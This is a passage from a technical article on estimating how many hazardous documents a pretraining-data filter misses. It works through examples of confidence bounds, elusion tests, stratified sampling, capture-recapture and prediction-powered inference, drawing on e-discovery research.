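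Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had an F1 of only 0.78. This is far below the 0.96 that Chen and colleagues measured on synthetic documents, but it is much better evidence about what the filter would miss. At the threshold with the highest F1, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the training data. For their main filter, they chose a lower threshold, which removed 20% of the corpus by length. On the test set, this filter caught 99% of medical documents with a precision of 45%.

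The 99% still depends on the language model's labels. The model's F1 was 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand, and any medical document it failed to recognise does not count as a miss. The method also worked because medicine is a common topic on educational web pages. In the running example, 50,000 random documents would contain about five hazardous ones, far too few to train or test a classifier.

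*DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for a rare target, pages of printed or handwritten music, among a library's 4 million scanned images. Counting the pages that the first-stage filter missed would have meant checking every image by hand. As a partial substitute, the team proposed training the filter again from a different random starting point and counting how many of 1,507 known music pages the new version missed. This can reveal misses that depend on chance in training, but not a type of page that both versions overlook, so the team describes the result as an estimate of the non-systematic part of the error. For a hazardous-data filter, the systematic part is probably the greater worry, because it can leave a whole category of documents in the corpus.

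### What a test score is good for

A filter's test score is easy to obtain and available before training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may otherwise learn only at the end of a long training run that its filtering was ineffective, and may have to retrain the model from scratch. A low score can prevent this. If a filter misses a third of the hazardous documents in a test set of ordinary, clearly written examples, the developer has good reason to fix it, whatever the mix of documents in the corpus.

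Test scores can also help a developer choose between filters. Rathi and Radford found that classifiers with better scores made more effective filters, which was not the case for the second step at Anthropic. Their scores may have been a better guide because they compared similar classifiers and had test pages from the corpus itself. A comparison is unfair if the developer used one of the filters to help select the test documents. For example, the original keyword list had 100% recall on the web documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, so a rival list could at best match it, even if it found far more target documents in the rest of the corpus.

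Developers can also use a test score to set the filter's threshold, but the threshold with the best F1 is seldom the right one for hazardous data. F1 weights precision and recall equally, whereas a developer may be willing to lose many harmless documents to remove one hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues removed roughly a tenth of their data with little effect on most general benchmarks, and came to see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much.

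Once a developer has tuned a filter on a set of documents, its score on those documents no longer tests how well it works on others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword list for removing text about AI, especially AI systems that turn against people. The team aimed to catch all 230 labelled examples of such text while removing less than 10% of the training data. The labelled documents came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from AI safety websites. Because 100% recall on these examples was a design target, reaching it gives no estimate of recall on the full training data. A developer who tunes a filter this way needs to test it on documents that were not used for tuning.

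The developer can use a test set to find the filter's weak categories by reporting recall separately for each kind of document. In the invented example, both test sets would show 98% for technical documents and 40% for everyday ones, even though their overall figures are 92% and 57%. The developer could then add everyday phrases to the keyword list or everyday examples to the classifier's training data. The 194 papers and rewrites that O'Brien and colleagues' list missed would be worth reading for the same reason, since they might be mostly exams or mostly about one topic. This breakdown covers only the kinds of document that somebody thought to collect, so the developer should look for examples in other languages, formats and vocabularies without using the filter to find them.

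## Estimating recall from a random sample

If a test set is drawn at random from the corpus, as Glarou and Jaggi's was, the developer can calculate a confidence bound, which limits how much of a good result could be luck. The bound doesn't account for labelling errors. The main drawback of random sampling is that it takes a lot of reading when hazardous documents are rare, because almost every document in the sample is harmless.

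### Sampling the whole corpus

To measure recall directly, the developer draws documents from the whole corpus, has assessors judge them, and sets the harmless ones aside. It then checks how many of the hazardous ones the filter had flagged:

estimated recall = hazardous documents in the sample that the filter flagged / all hazardous documents in the sample

The certainty of this estimate depends on how many hazardous documents the sample contains, and very little on how many documents people read. In a worked example from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, a lawyer reads 383 documents and finds eight relevant ones, six of which the software had also found. Estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%.

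That range is an exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934. A developer who wants to claim "at least" a certain recall needs only the lower end. If the sample contains h hazardous documents and the filter flagged x of them, the lower bound is the recall p at which the filter would flag x or more only 5% of the time:

sum of C(h, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(h − i), for i from x to h, = 0.05

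Here C(h, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents from h. When the filter flagged all h documents, the equation simplifies to p^h = 0.05, so the lower bound on recall is 74% for h = 10 and 95% for h = 59.

Lawyers commonly aim for a random sample that contains about 400 relevant documents. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm) reports that this estimates recall to within roughly five percentage points either way. For example, if the search found 300 of the 400, the interval for recall is 70.5% to 79.2%. Getting 400 relevant documents requires sampling about 400 / prevalence documents, which is 4,000 if a tenth of the collection is relevant and 40,000 if a hundredth is. In the running example, where one document in 10,000 is hazardous, it requires sampling 4 million. The filter would have flagged about 392 of the 400 hazardous documents in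 that sample, and the developer could claim recall of at least 96%.

The direct method has two practical advantages. First, it measures the recall of the whole search, so a developer with a keyword list and a classifier doesn't have to measure the recall of each and multiply the results. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend a single sample across the full corpus whenever a legal review combines several methods. Second, assessors review flagged and unflagged documents together. Dimm points out that if assessors become stricter or more lenient, the change then affects both kinds of document instead of only one.

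### Sampling the two sets separately

The developer can instead draw one sample from the flagged set and another from the unflagged set, and scale each up:

found = size of flagged set × hazardous share of the flagged sample

missed = size of unflagged set × hazardous share of the unflagged sample

estimated recall = found / (found + missed)

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, shows that this estimate tends to be too high when the unflagged sample contains few relevant documents. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. An evaluator reads 100 documents from each set, and the unretrieved sample contains three relevant ones on average. Estimated recall is about 17% if that sample contains five, about 50% if it contains one, and 100% if it contains none. The overestimates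 are larger than the underestimates, so the average estimate is 31%.

The effect is much stronger in the running example. Suppose the developer knows that the filter found 98,000 hazardous documents, and reads 10,000 unflagged ones. There is a 98% chance that none of the 10,000 will be hazardous, and estimated recall will then be 100%. If one is hazardous, it stands for 99,000 missed documents, and the estimate drops to about 50%. No sample of this size can produce an estimate near the true recall of 98%. Webber adds that people who check their own searches have a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss.

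An interval or bound would show how weak such a sample is, if the developer calculates it properly. Webber compared nine methods of calculating intervals. The organisers of the TREC Legal Track had used a normal approximation, which assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. When the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, this method estimates recall at 100%, with an interval of zero width. Applied to the 2009 results, it gave one team an upper limit on recall of 107%. In simulations modelled on lawsuits, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average.

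Webber recommends a Bayesian method. For each set, the evaluator starts from a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, and updates it with the sample. This gives a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in the set. The evaluator then uses a computer to draw a number from each set's distribution 40,000 times, calculate recall each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the lawsuit simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they were 28 percentage points wide on average.

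### Why two samples save so little reading

Some lawyers hoped that two estimates would need much less reading than one direct measurement. Their method, known as eRecall, estimates the total number of relevant documents from one sample and the number missed from another:

eRecall = 1 − (elusion × size of unflagged set) / total relevant documents

Proponents suggested about 385 documents for each sample. Dimm, in *eRecall*, argues that the method needs as many documents as estimating recall directly to reach the same certainty. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 385 contains about four relevant documents, but could easily contain two or seven by chance. The sample of unflagged documents contains even fewer relevant ones. Dividing one of these uncertain numbers by the other makes the result even less certain. Dimm cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which 770 documents at 1% prevalence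 gave recall estimates that were wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

The running example shows the same thing more simply. The unflagged set is 99% of the corpus, so a random sample of the whole corpus is almost entirely unflagged documents. To show 95% recall directly, the developer needs a sample with 59 hazardous documents, all flagged, which takes about 590,000 random documents, of which about 584,000 are unflagged. Reading only unflagged documents, and treating the count of 98,000 flagged hazardous documents as known, still requires 576,000.

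Sampling the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately can reduce the reading needed when recall is low. In Webber's example, where the search missed three-quarters of the relevant documents, two samples of equal size give about the same certainty as a direct sample of the whole collection that is twice their combined size. Relevant documents found by the search are scarce in the direct sample, and sampling the retrieved set separately provides more of them. When a filter has high recall, the missed documents are the scarce ones, and the developer can find them only by reading the unflagged set.

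### What a clean sample shows

An elusion test uses only a sample of the unflagged set. If none of the n documents in the sample is hazardous, the upper bound on elusion, e, is the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e is approximately 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a clean sample of 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The developer has 990 million unflagged documents, so up to 297,000 hazardous ones may remain. Recall is then at least 98,000 / (98,000 + 297,000), or about 25%.

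An equation from Dimm, put in the terms used here, shows why elusion can be low even when recall is poor:

elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall) / unflagged share of the corpus

In the running example, a filter that flagged ten million documents, none of them hazardous, would have an elusion of about one in 10,000. Its developer could truthfully report that 99.99% of the remaining documents were harmless, but this would also have been true before any filtering.

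To show that recall is at least 95%, the developer works backwards from the claim:

1. If 98,000 documents are to be at least 95% of the total, the filter can have missed no more than 98,000 × 5/95, or 5,158.
2. In an unflagged set of 990 million, 5,158 documents is an elusion of 5.21 per million.
3. By the rule of three, a clean sample must contain 3 / 0.00000521 documents, or about 576,000.

Reading a sample of about 576,000 documents at 20 a minute would take 480 hours. If a language model with 90% sensitivity screens the documents first and experts check the ones it flags, the sample has to grow to about 640,000, because the model would miss a tenth of any hazardous documents in it.

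Most good filters would fail this test. Even if true recall is 98%, the 2,000 missed documents are about 2.02 per million of the unflagged set, so a sample of 576,000 contains 1.16 of them on average and has about a 31% chance of containing none. True recall would have to be 98.8% for an even chance of drawing a sample with no missed documents.

Dimm found the same weakness in a less demanding test. A clean sample of about 12 / prevalence documents can show that recall is above 70%, with a 2.5% risk of passing a search whose recall is only 70%. This requires far less reading than the direct method's 400 / prevalence, but a search is more likely to fail than pass unless its recall is over 94%. Dimm therefore calls the test useless. This seems too harsh for a filter with very high recall, or for a developer willing to make a modest claim, but a developer should know the odds of passing before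 drawing the sample.

Webber's Bayesian method requires a smaller sample, but it is designed to be right 95% of the time on average over many collections, not for each one. Used for a one-sided bound, its starting assumption replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 1.9, so a sample of 369,000 clean documents would pass. If true recall were just under 95%, a sample of that size would still contain only clean documents about 15% of the time, three times the stated error rate. Webber did not test one-sided bounds, and notes that a guaranteed minimum requires an exact method.

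### A larger sample or a lower claim

A developer that cannot accept a 69% chance of failure can claim a lower recall. The table shows the case where the filter found 98,000 hazardous documents and its true recall is 98%.

| Claim: recall is at least | Most the filter can have missed | Clean sample needed | Chance that the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98,000 | 30,000 | 94% |
| 75% | 32,667 | 91,000 | 83% |
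| 90% | 10,889 | 273,000 | 58% |
| 95% | 5,158 | 576,000 | 31% |
| 97% | 3,031 | 980,000 | 14% |

A stronger claim requires a larger sample, and is less likely to succeed because that sample is more likely to include one of the 2,000 missed documents.

The other option is to read more documents and allow some misses. This doesn't strengthen the claim, but it makes a good search less likely to fail by bad luck. A developer who reads just over 3 million unflagged documents could find up to nine hazardous ones and still show 95% recall. A filter with 98% recall would pass this test about 91% of the time. Dimm describes the same choice for direct recall. Finding 80 of 100 relevant documents supports about the same lower limit on recall as finding 300 of 400, roughly 70%. If true recall is 80%, the larger sample almost always meets its requirement, while the smaller one does about half the time.

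A developer can also fix the sample size without fixing the claim, and report whatever bound the sample supports. The results for 576,000 unflagged documents would be:

| Hazardous documents in the sample | Recall is at least | Chance of this result if true recall is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 31% |
| 1 | 92% | 36% |
| 2 | 90% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 8% |

The developer then has a 97% chance of being able to claim recall of at least 88%, and the reading is never wasted. This is probably the better plan when nobody has set a required level of recall. If a policy or regulator requires 95%, the developer needs to read the 3 million documents or use a filter that misses far fewer than 2,000 hazardous ones.

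Dimm proposes a test whose sample grows only when the result is close. Suppose the minimum acceptable recall is 90%. The developer reads random documents from the whole corpus until it has found 25 hazardous ones. The filter passes if it flagged all 25 and fails if it flagged 20 or fewer. Otherwise the developer continues to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400 hazardous documents, with new limits at each stage. Dimm set the limits so that a filter with recall below 85% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with recall above 95% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. Testing a filter with 98% recall would take about 45 hazardous documents on average, which means reading some 450,000 random ones in the running example.

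This test gives only a pass or a fail. A recall estimate from the same documents would be biased, because a lucky run ends the test early. The test's limits have to be set in advance to allow for every stage. Repeating an ordinary test until a sample passes makes no such allowance, and Lewis and colleagues show that if a search stops when its estimated recall first reaches the target, its true recall will typically be below the target.

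### Errors in the number found

So far we have treated the 98,000 found as a known number. Lawyers often do the same when they calculate recall from an elusion sample alone, reasoning that reviewers have read every document they counted as relevant. But reviewers can mark irrelevant documents as relevant or miss relevant ones, and an elusion sample doesn't reveal either kind of mistake.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example. Reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software left 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant were marked correctly, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Recall is therefore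 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Large gaps also occur in practice. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) compared two review tools on 169,000 documents from a lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company, with experienced barristers as the reviewers. For six of the ten requests, they could compare one tool's elusion-based recall with an estimate based on samples from every group of documents. An independent reviewer had judged those samples blind.

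| Request | Recall from the elusion sample | Recall from blind samples of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 55% |

The elusion figure was 16 to 36 percentage points higher for five requests and 14 points lower for the other. When an independent reviewer reread the elusion samples, estimated recall on the same documents fell from 91% to 40% for request 9 and rose from 67% to 93% for request 7. O’Halloran and colleagues argue that elusion tests should no longer be used as proof of an adequate search, and the rereading suggests that the problem is real. Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, developed the rival tool in the comparison, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour one way of measuring recall over another.

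ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100% and a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%. Redgrave attributes the difference to relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly marked as irrelevant. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who usually want stricter checks on the other side's search, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Before the study appeared, at least two US courts had refused to accept elusion samples alone.

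O'Halloran and colleagues describe one typical elusion sample as 2,395 documents, with a target margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. This margin applies to elusion, not to recall. In the running example, 2.5% of the unflagged set is about 25 million documents, roughly 250 times the number of hazardous documents in the entire corpus.

Similar errors can occur with a filter. If the developer counted all ten million flagged documents as hazardous, a clean sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would appear to show recall of at least 97%, instead of 25%. A two-step filter can also hide misses. When a classifier clears a document that the keyword list had flagged, that document goes into training, so it belongs in the unflagged set. A developer who sampled only documents that the keyword list hadn't flagged would miss any hazardous ones that the classifier had wrongly cleared.

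Blind labelling matters particularly for an elusion test because, as Dimm notes, labelling one borderline document harmless can turn a failure into a pass. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues hold in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that recall estimates are valid only when the judgments they are based on are independent of the search.

### How uncertain the 98,000 is

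The developer also has to use a sample to estimate how many hazardous documents were found. If ten of 1,000 documents sampled at random from 10 million flagged documents are hazardous, the estimate is 100,000, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 48,000 to 183,000. The lower end matters for the claim because, if fewer hazardous documents were found, the same number of missed documents is a larger share of the total.

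A simple way to combine the two samples is to split the 5% error allowance between them. The developer calculates a lower bound on the number found and an upper bound on the number missed, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is then no more than 5%. With 2.5%, the rule of three becomes a rule of 3.7. For ten hazardous documents in 1,000 flagged ones, and none in 576,000 unflagged ones, the calculation is:

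- found: at least 48,000
- missed: at most 3.69 / 576,000 × 990 million, or about 6,300
- recall: at least 48,000 / 54,300, or 88%

The claimed recall has fallen from 95% to 88%, mostly because the flagged sample is small. Enlarging that sample takes comparatively little work. A sample of 50,000 flagged documents would contain about 490 hazardous ones, raising the lower bound on the number found to about 89,500. If a sample of about 775,000 unflagged documents then contained no hazardous ones, the results would support a claim of 95% recall.

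In a range of simulated searches, Webber found that intervals stayed close to their narrowest when 20% of the reading went to the retrieved set and 80% to the rest. The running example, with 1% precision and 98% recall, is more extreme than those searches, and its 50,000 flagged documents are only 6% of the reading. Dividing the error allowance unevenly, with 1% for the number found and 4% for the number missed, shrinks the unflagged sample to about 690,000 documents. A filter with 98% recall would still have only a one in four chance of a clean sample.

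## Sampling when hazardous documents are very rare

A simple random sample gives every unflagged document the same chance of selection, but some are much more likely to be hazardous than others. For example, a document that scored just below the filter's threshold is more likely to be hazardous than one that scored close to zero. Developers can use these scores, a second search, planted documents or a cheap model to learn more from each expert label. Most of the resulting reduction in labeling depends on an assumption about the documents that the filter missed.

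### Reading more where the scores are high

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the unflagged set into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 missed documents in the running example are among the 1 million highest-scoring unflagged ones. A random sample of 20,000 from that million will contain about 30 hazardous documents, while a sample of the same size from the whole unflagged set would probably contain none. If the classifier scored only documents that had passed a keyword list, the developer has to score the rest before dividing the unflagged set by score.

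The developer can't simply add up the finds, because the sample over-represents high scores. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by weighting each hazardous document in the sample by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number missed = sum of 1 / πi over the hazardous documents in the sample

Here πi is the chance that document i enters the sample. For the top million it is 20,000 in 1 million, or 1 in 50, so each of the 30 hazardous documents found counts as 50, and the estimate for that stratum is 1,500. The estimator is unbiased because a hazardous document with a 1 in 50 chance adds 50 to the total one time in 50 and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimator remains unbiased however bad the scores are, provided every document has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled.

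### Why the low-scoring documents still dominate

The other 989 million documents contain the remaining 500 misses, but the developer doesn't know that there are only 500. If the developer samples 20,000 of these documents and finds none hazardous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 148,000 hazardous documents in this stratum. To lower that bound to about 5,200, the developer would have to label about 575,000 documents and find none hazardous, which is almost as many labels as without stratification.

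The developer then has to add the top million back in. If the 5% error allowance is split evenly between the two strata, there are at most about 2,100 hazardous documents in the top million and 6,300 in the rest. The filter's recall is therefore at least 92%, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the low-scoring documents. A single hazardous document in the low-scoring sample would add 1,720 to the estimated total, more than all 30 hazardous documents found in the sample from the top million.

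The 20,000 labels are still useful because they show that the threshold is too high. If the developer also removes the whole top million, which is another 0.1% of the corpus, the filter will have found 99,500 hazardous documents and missed 500. Showing 95% recall still takes a clean sample of about 566,000 documents, but the chance that the sample is clean rises from 31% to 75% because fewer misses remain.

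Cleverer sampling can't avoid most of this labeling. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that any audit that can reliably show that fewer than m relevant items were missed, when in fact none were, must label on the order of N0 / m of the N0 unflagged items. This holds even if the audit chooses each item based on earlier labels, and even if labels in the flagged set don't count toward the total. With too few labels from the unflagged set, the results would look the same whether the remaining documents were harmless or included m hazardous ones. A random sample that turns up no hazardous documents needs about 3 × N0 / m labels for 95% confidence, so other methods can improve on it only by a constant factor.

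The theorem covers audits that are valid wherever the hazardous documents are, so a developer who wants to label far fewer documents has to assume something about where the hazardous ones are. One option is to treat the classifier's scores as probabilities and add them up over the unread documents to estimate how many are hazardous. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimate recall this way. They point out that the probabilities must be well calibrated, so that 1% of all documents with a predicted probability of 1% are relevant, and that such assumptions rarely hold exactly. In the running example, an average probability of one in a million for the low-scoring documents implies 989 misses among them and recall of about 98%, while one in 100,000 implies 9,890 misses and recall of about 90%. Checking which is right would again take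 hundreds of thousands of labels.

### Unequal sampling in practice

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, built unequal sampling into a one-phase review. In each round, their system trains a model on the labels so far and ranks the whole collection. It then draws documents at random, with probability proportional to log(N / r), where N is the number of documents and r is the document's rank. In a collection of a million, the top document is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one halfway down. Reviewers label the drawn documents, and the system updates its Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total number of relevant documents. The review stops when the number found reaches the target share of that estimate or, in a more cautious version, of the estimate plus one standard deviation.

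With a target of 100%, average recall was between 99.2% and 100% on five test collections of medical abstracts and e-mails, but reviewers had to read 63% to 83% of the documents to reach this. With lower targets, the estimates were too low, so the reviews stopped early. On two requests for Enron e-mails, a target of 80% produced recall of 68%, even though reviewers had read 79% of the collection. This test was particularly hard because the method needs so much memory that Li and Kanoulas had to split the larger collections into batches of 1,000 documents and train a separate model on each.

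Sampling also slows the search. On one set of medical abstracts, reading in ranked order found every relevant document after 40% of the collection. At that point the sampling method had found only 85%, but it had also estimated the total with an error of about 10%. That may be a good trade for a medical review of 6,000 abstracts. But a developer can't read 60% of a billion documents, so the stopping procedure isn't useful for training data, though the estimator is.

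The social media company Pinterest uses the same principle on a much larger scale to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

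Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting the sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because violating items with low scores were then very unlikely to be drawn, and any that were drawn each counted as a very large number of items. When they deliberately made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

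When hazardous documents are much rarer, a poor score may not even widen the interval. Suppose the developer labels 20,000 documents from the top million and 20,000 from the rest, and finds 30 hazardous ones, all in the top million. The usual interval for a Horvitz-Thompson estimate depends on the variation among the finds, so a stratum with no finds adds nothing to its width. The interval would run from about 960 to 2,040 missed documents. If the rest of the unflagged set held 20,000 hazardous documents, the developer would still have a two in three chance of finding none there, and recall would be 82% rather than the roughly 98% the interval suggests. A developer should therefore calculate an exact bound for each stratum, as above, and add the bounds.

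More adaptive methods have a similar weakness. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to select each item to label from all those that remain, and retrains it as labels arrive. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size if every remaining item keeps a minimum chance of selection, but the confidence interval relies on a large-sample approximation. Wu and colleagues found that the interval was sometimes too narrow with few labels, and added a correction. The corrected intervals had close to the stated coverage on eight datasets, but this is weak evidence that they would be reliable when the expected number of hazardous documents found is below one.

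### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture and recapture, and it also works with two searches of the same corpus. Say search A finds 800 hazardous documents, search B finds 500, and 400 are common to both. B has found half of A's documents. If B finds half of all hazardous documents, its 500 finds imply a total of 1,000:

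estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000

Together the searches found 800 + 500 − 400 = 900 documents, so their combined recall appears to be 90%. Experts have to label only the documents that at least one search flagged, or samples of them.

That should arouse suspicion, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that labels from the flagged set alone can't establish any useful limit on what was missed. Capture and recapture avoids this problem by assuming that the two searches are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a document because A found it. The assumption fails if both searches miss the same kinds of document, such as those in a language, file format or coded wording that neither can handle. Suppose the corpus holds another 1,000 hazardous documents in a language that neither search covers. The three counts and the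 estimate of 1,000 stay the same, but true recall is 45%. The usual 95% interval would run from about 970 to 1,030, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

Even a partial blind spot is enough to cause problems. In this example, each search finds 80% of technical documents and 20% of everyday ones, and the searches are independent within each kind.

| Kind of document | In the corpus | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
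|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Everyday | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 680 |

The formula gives a total of 1,000 × 1,000 / 680, or about 1,470. The searches found 1,320 different documents, so recall appears to be 90% when it is really 66%. If the developer designed B to find what A misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate of recall will be too low instead of too high.

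The two stages of a filter can't serve as the two searches if the classifier runs only on documents the keyword list flagged, because the list has then already found everything the classifier finds. If the list finds 800 hazardous documents and the classifier keeps 500 of them, the overlap is 500 and the formula estimates a total of 800 × 500 / 500 = 800, so the list appears to have found everything, however much it missed. The developer could run the classifier on the whole corpus instead, but the two searches would still miss some of the same documents if the classifier was trained on documents the list selected, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier partly was.

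### Chao's estimator

With more than two searches, a developer can use the number of documents that only one search found. If there are many of these and few that two searches found, the searches have probably missed many more. Anne Chao's estimator, published in 1987, turns this into a formula:

estimated number missed = f1² / (2 × f2)

Here f1 is the number of documents that exactly one search found, and f2 is the number that exactly two found. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, applied the estimator to a review with five automated searchers. Four used different kinds of classifier, and one picked documents at random. Each searcher learned only from documents it had proposed, and if two proposed the same document, both received the reviewer's label.

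In the worked example, 120 of 2,481 scientific abstracts were relevant. After 500 decisions, the review had found 92 of them. Of these, 40 had been found by exactly one searcher and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24 missed abstracts, for an estimated total of 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

Chao's estimator allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but in that case it gives only a lower bound on the total, so estimated recall is likely to be too high. A document that no searcher can recognise doesn't add to f1 or f2, the numbers of documents found by exactly one and exactly two searchers. Bron and colleagues argue that their searchers are independent because one searcher's find doesn't change another's chance of finding the same document. But all four classifiers represented documents by the same word counts, so unusual wording could make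 all of them miss the same document. The random searcher was meant to guard against this, but it offers little protection when only a few documents in a million are hazardous.

The method was tested on 94 collections with 30 different sets of starting documents, or 2,820 runs in all. The cautious rule stopped a run when the number of documents found reached 95% of the upper end of the interval. Average recall was 95.9% after reading 40% of the documents, but only 70% of runs reached 95% recall, so the rule is a poor basis for a 95% confidence claim. When the rule used the estimate itself instead of the upper end, average recall was 84% and only 10% of runs reached the target. Part of the reason may be that the system checked its estimate after every ten decisions, which gave it many chances to stop when the estimate happened to be too low.

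Other methods reached the target more often but required more reading. The cautious version of Li and Kanoulas's method reached it in 89% of runs, but reviewers read 74% of the documents. Yang and colleagues' method, which adds up classifier probabilities, stopped too late, at an average recall of 98% when the target was 70%. In most of these collections, more than one document in 100 was relevant, so the results are weak evidence of how any of the methods would perform on a training corpus where hazardous documents are very rare.

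### Planted test documents

A developer can also plant hazardous documents in the corpus and count how many the filter finds. This requires no labels from the unflagged set, since the developer knows which documents it planted. If the filter flags all 59 planted documents, recall on documents of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If it flags 45 of 50, estimated recall is 90%, so if the filter also found 98,000 real hazardous documents, the estimated total would be about 109,000. This is the same capture and recapture formula, with the planted documents in place of the marked fish.

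Using planted documents to estimate how many hazardous documents a filter finds assumes that the filter is as likely to find a real one as a planted one. Planted documents written by one model may share a style that a classifier easily detects, and those written by the filter's developers are likely to use words the developers also thought of when building the filter. A separate team can reduce this problem by adapting real documents that it found without the filter and varying their language, format and vocabulary. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* includes "stress-test certificates" for this kind of check, but they apply only to types of variation that the tester declares in advance.

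Planting documents in the corpus tests the whole pipeline, so it can reveal faults that scoring a separate test set would miss, such as software that cuts off long documents, fails to read a file format or skips a batch of files. The developer has to record every planted document and, before training, remove them all along with any copies the pipeline made. Otherwise the check would add hazardous material to the training data.

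Testing a search with naturally occurring documents avoids the problem of resemblance. In the Target method, which Cormack and Grossman proposed in 2016, reviewers draw random documents until they have found ten relevant ones, hide these from the search system, and stop the search when it has found all ten again. The method aims for at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. It reached 70% in 97% of Bron and colleagues' runs, and average recall was 92%. In the running example, however, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random documents to find ten hazardous ones.

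### Cheap model labels corrected by experts

In two-phase sampling, which is unrelated to the two-phase reviews that lawyers use, a cheap method labels a large sample and experts label part of it. Prediction-powered inference is a recent version of this. The model's labels supply a first estimate, and the expert labels show how far to correct it:

estimated share = model's share in the large sample − average of (model label − expert label) in the small sample

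Each label is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. If the model marks 30% of the large sample as hazardous, and marks five percentage points more than the experts do on the documents they share, the estimate is 25%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid, provided the model did not learn from the same expert labels. In one simulation with 200 expert labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time when the same labels were used to train the model and correct its estimate. Cross-fitting, which predicts each document's label using a model trained on other documents, raised this to 94.0%.

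Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the model is perfect. A tuned version, which gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, was more precise still. With a model that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. But the lowest prevalence they simulated was 10%.

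At 2 hazardous documents per million, however, their formulas show that a model's labels barely help at best. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels the whole unflagged set, its false alarms outnumber the hazardous documents by about 500 to one, so the correction is mostly an estimate of the false-alarm rate. The basic method would need about 500 times as many random expert labels as ignoring the model. The tuned version gives the model almost no weight and saves less than 0.2% of the expert labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise derives sample sizes that reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions are uninformative.

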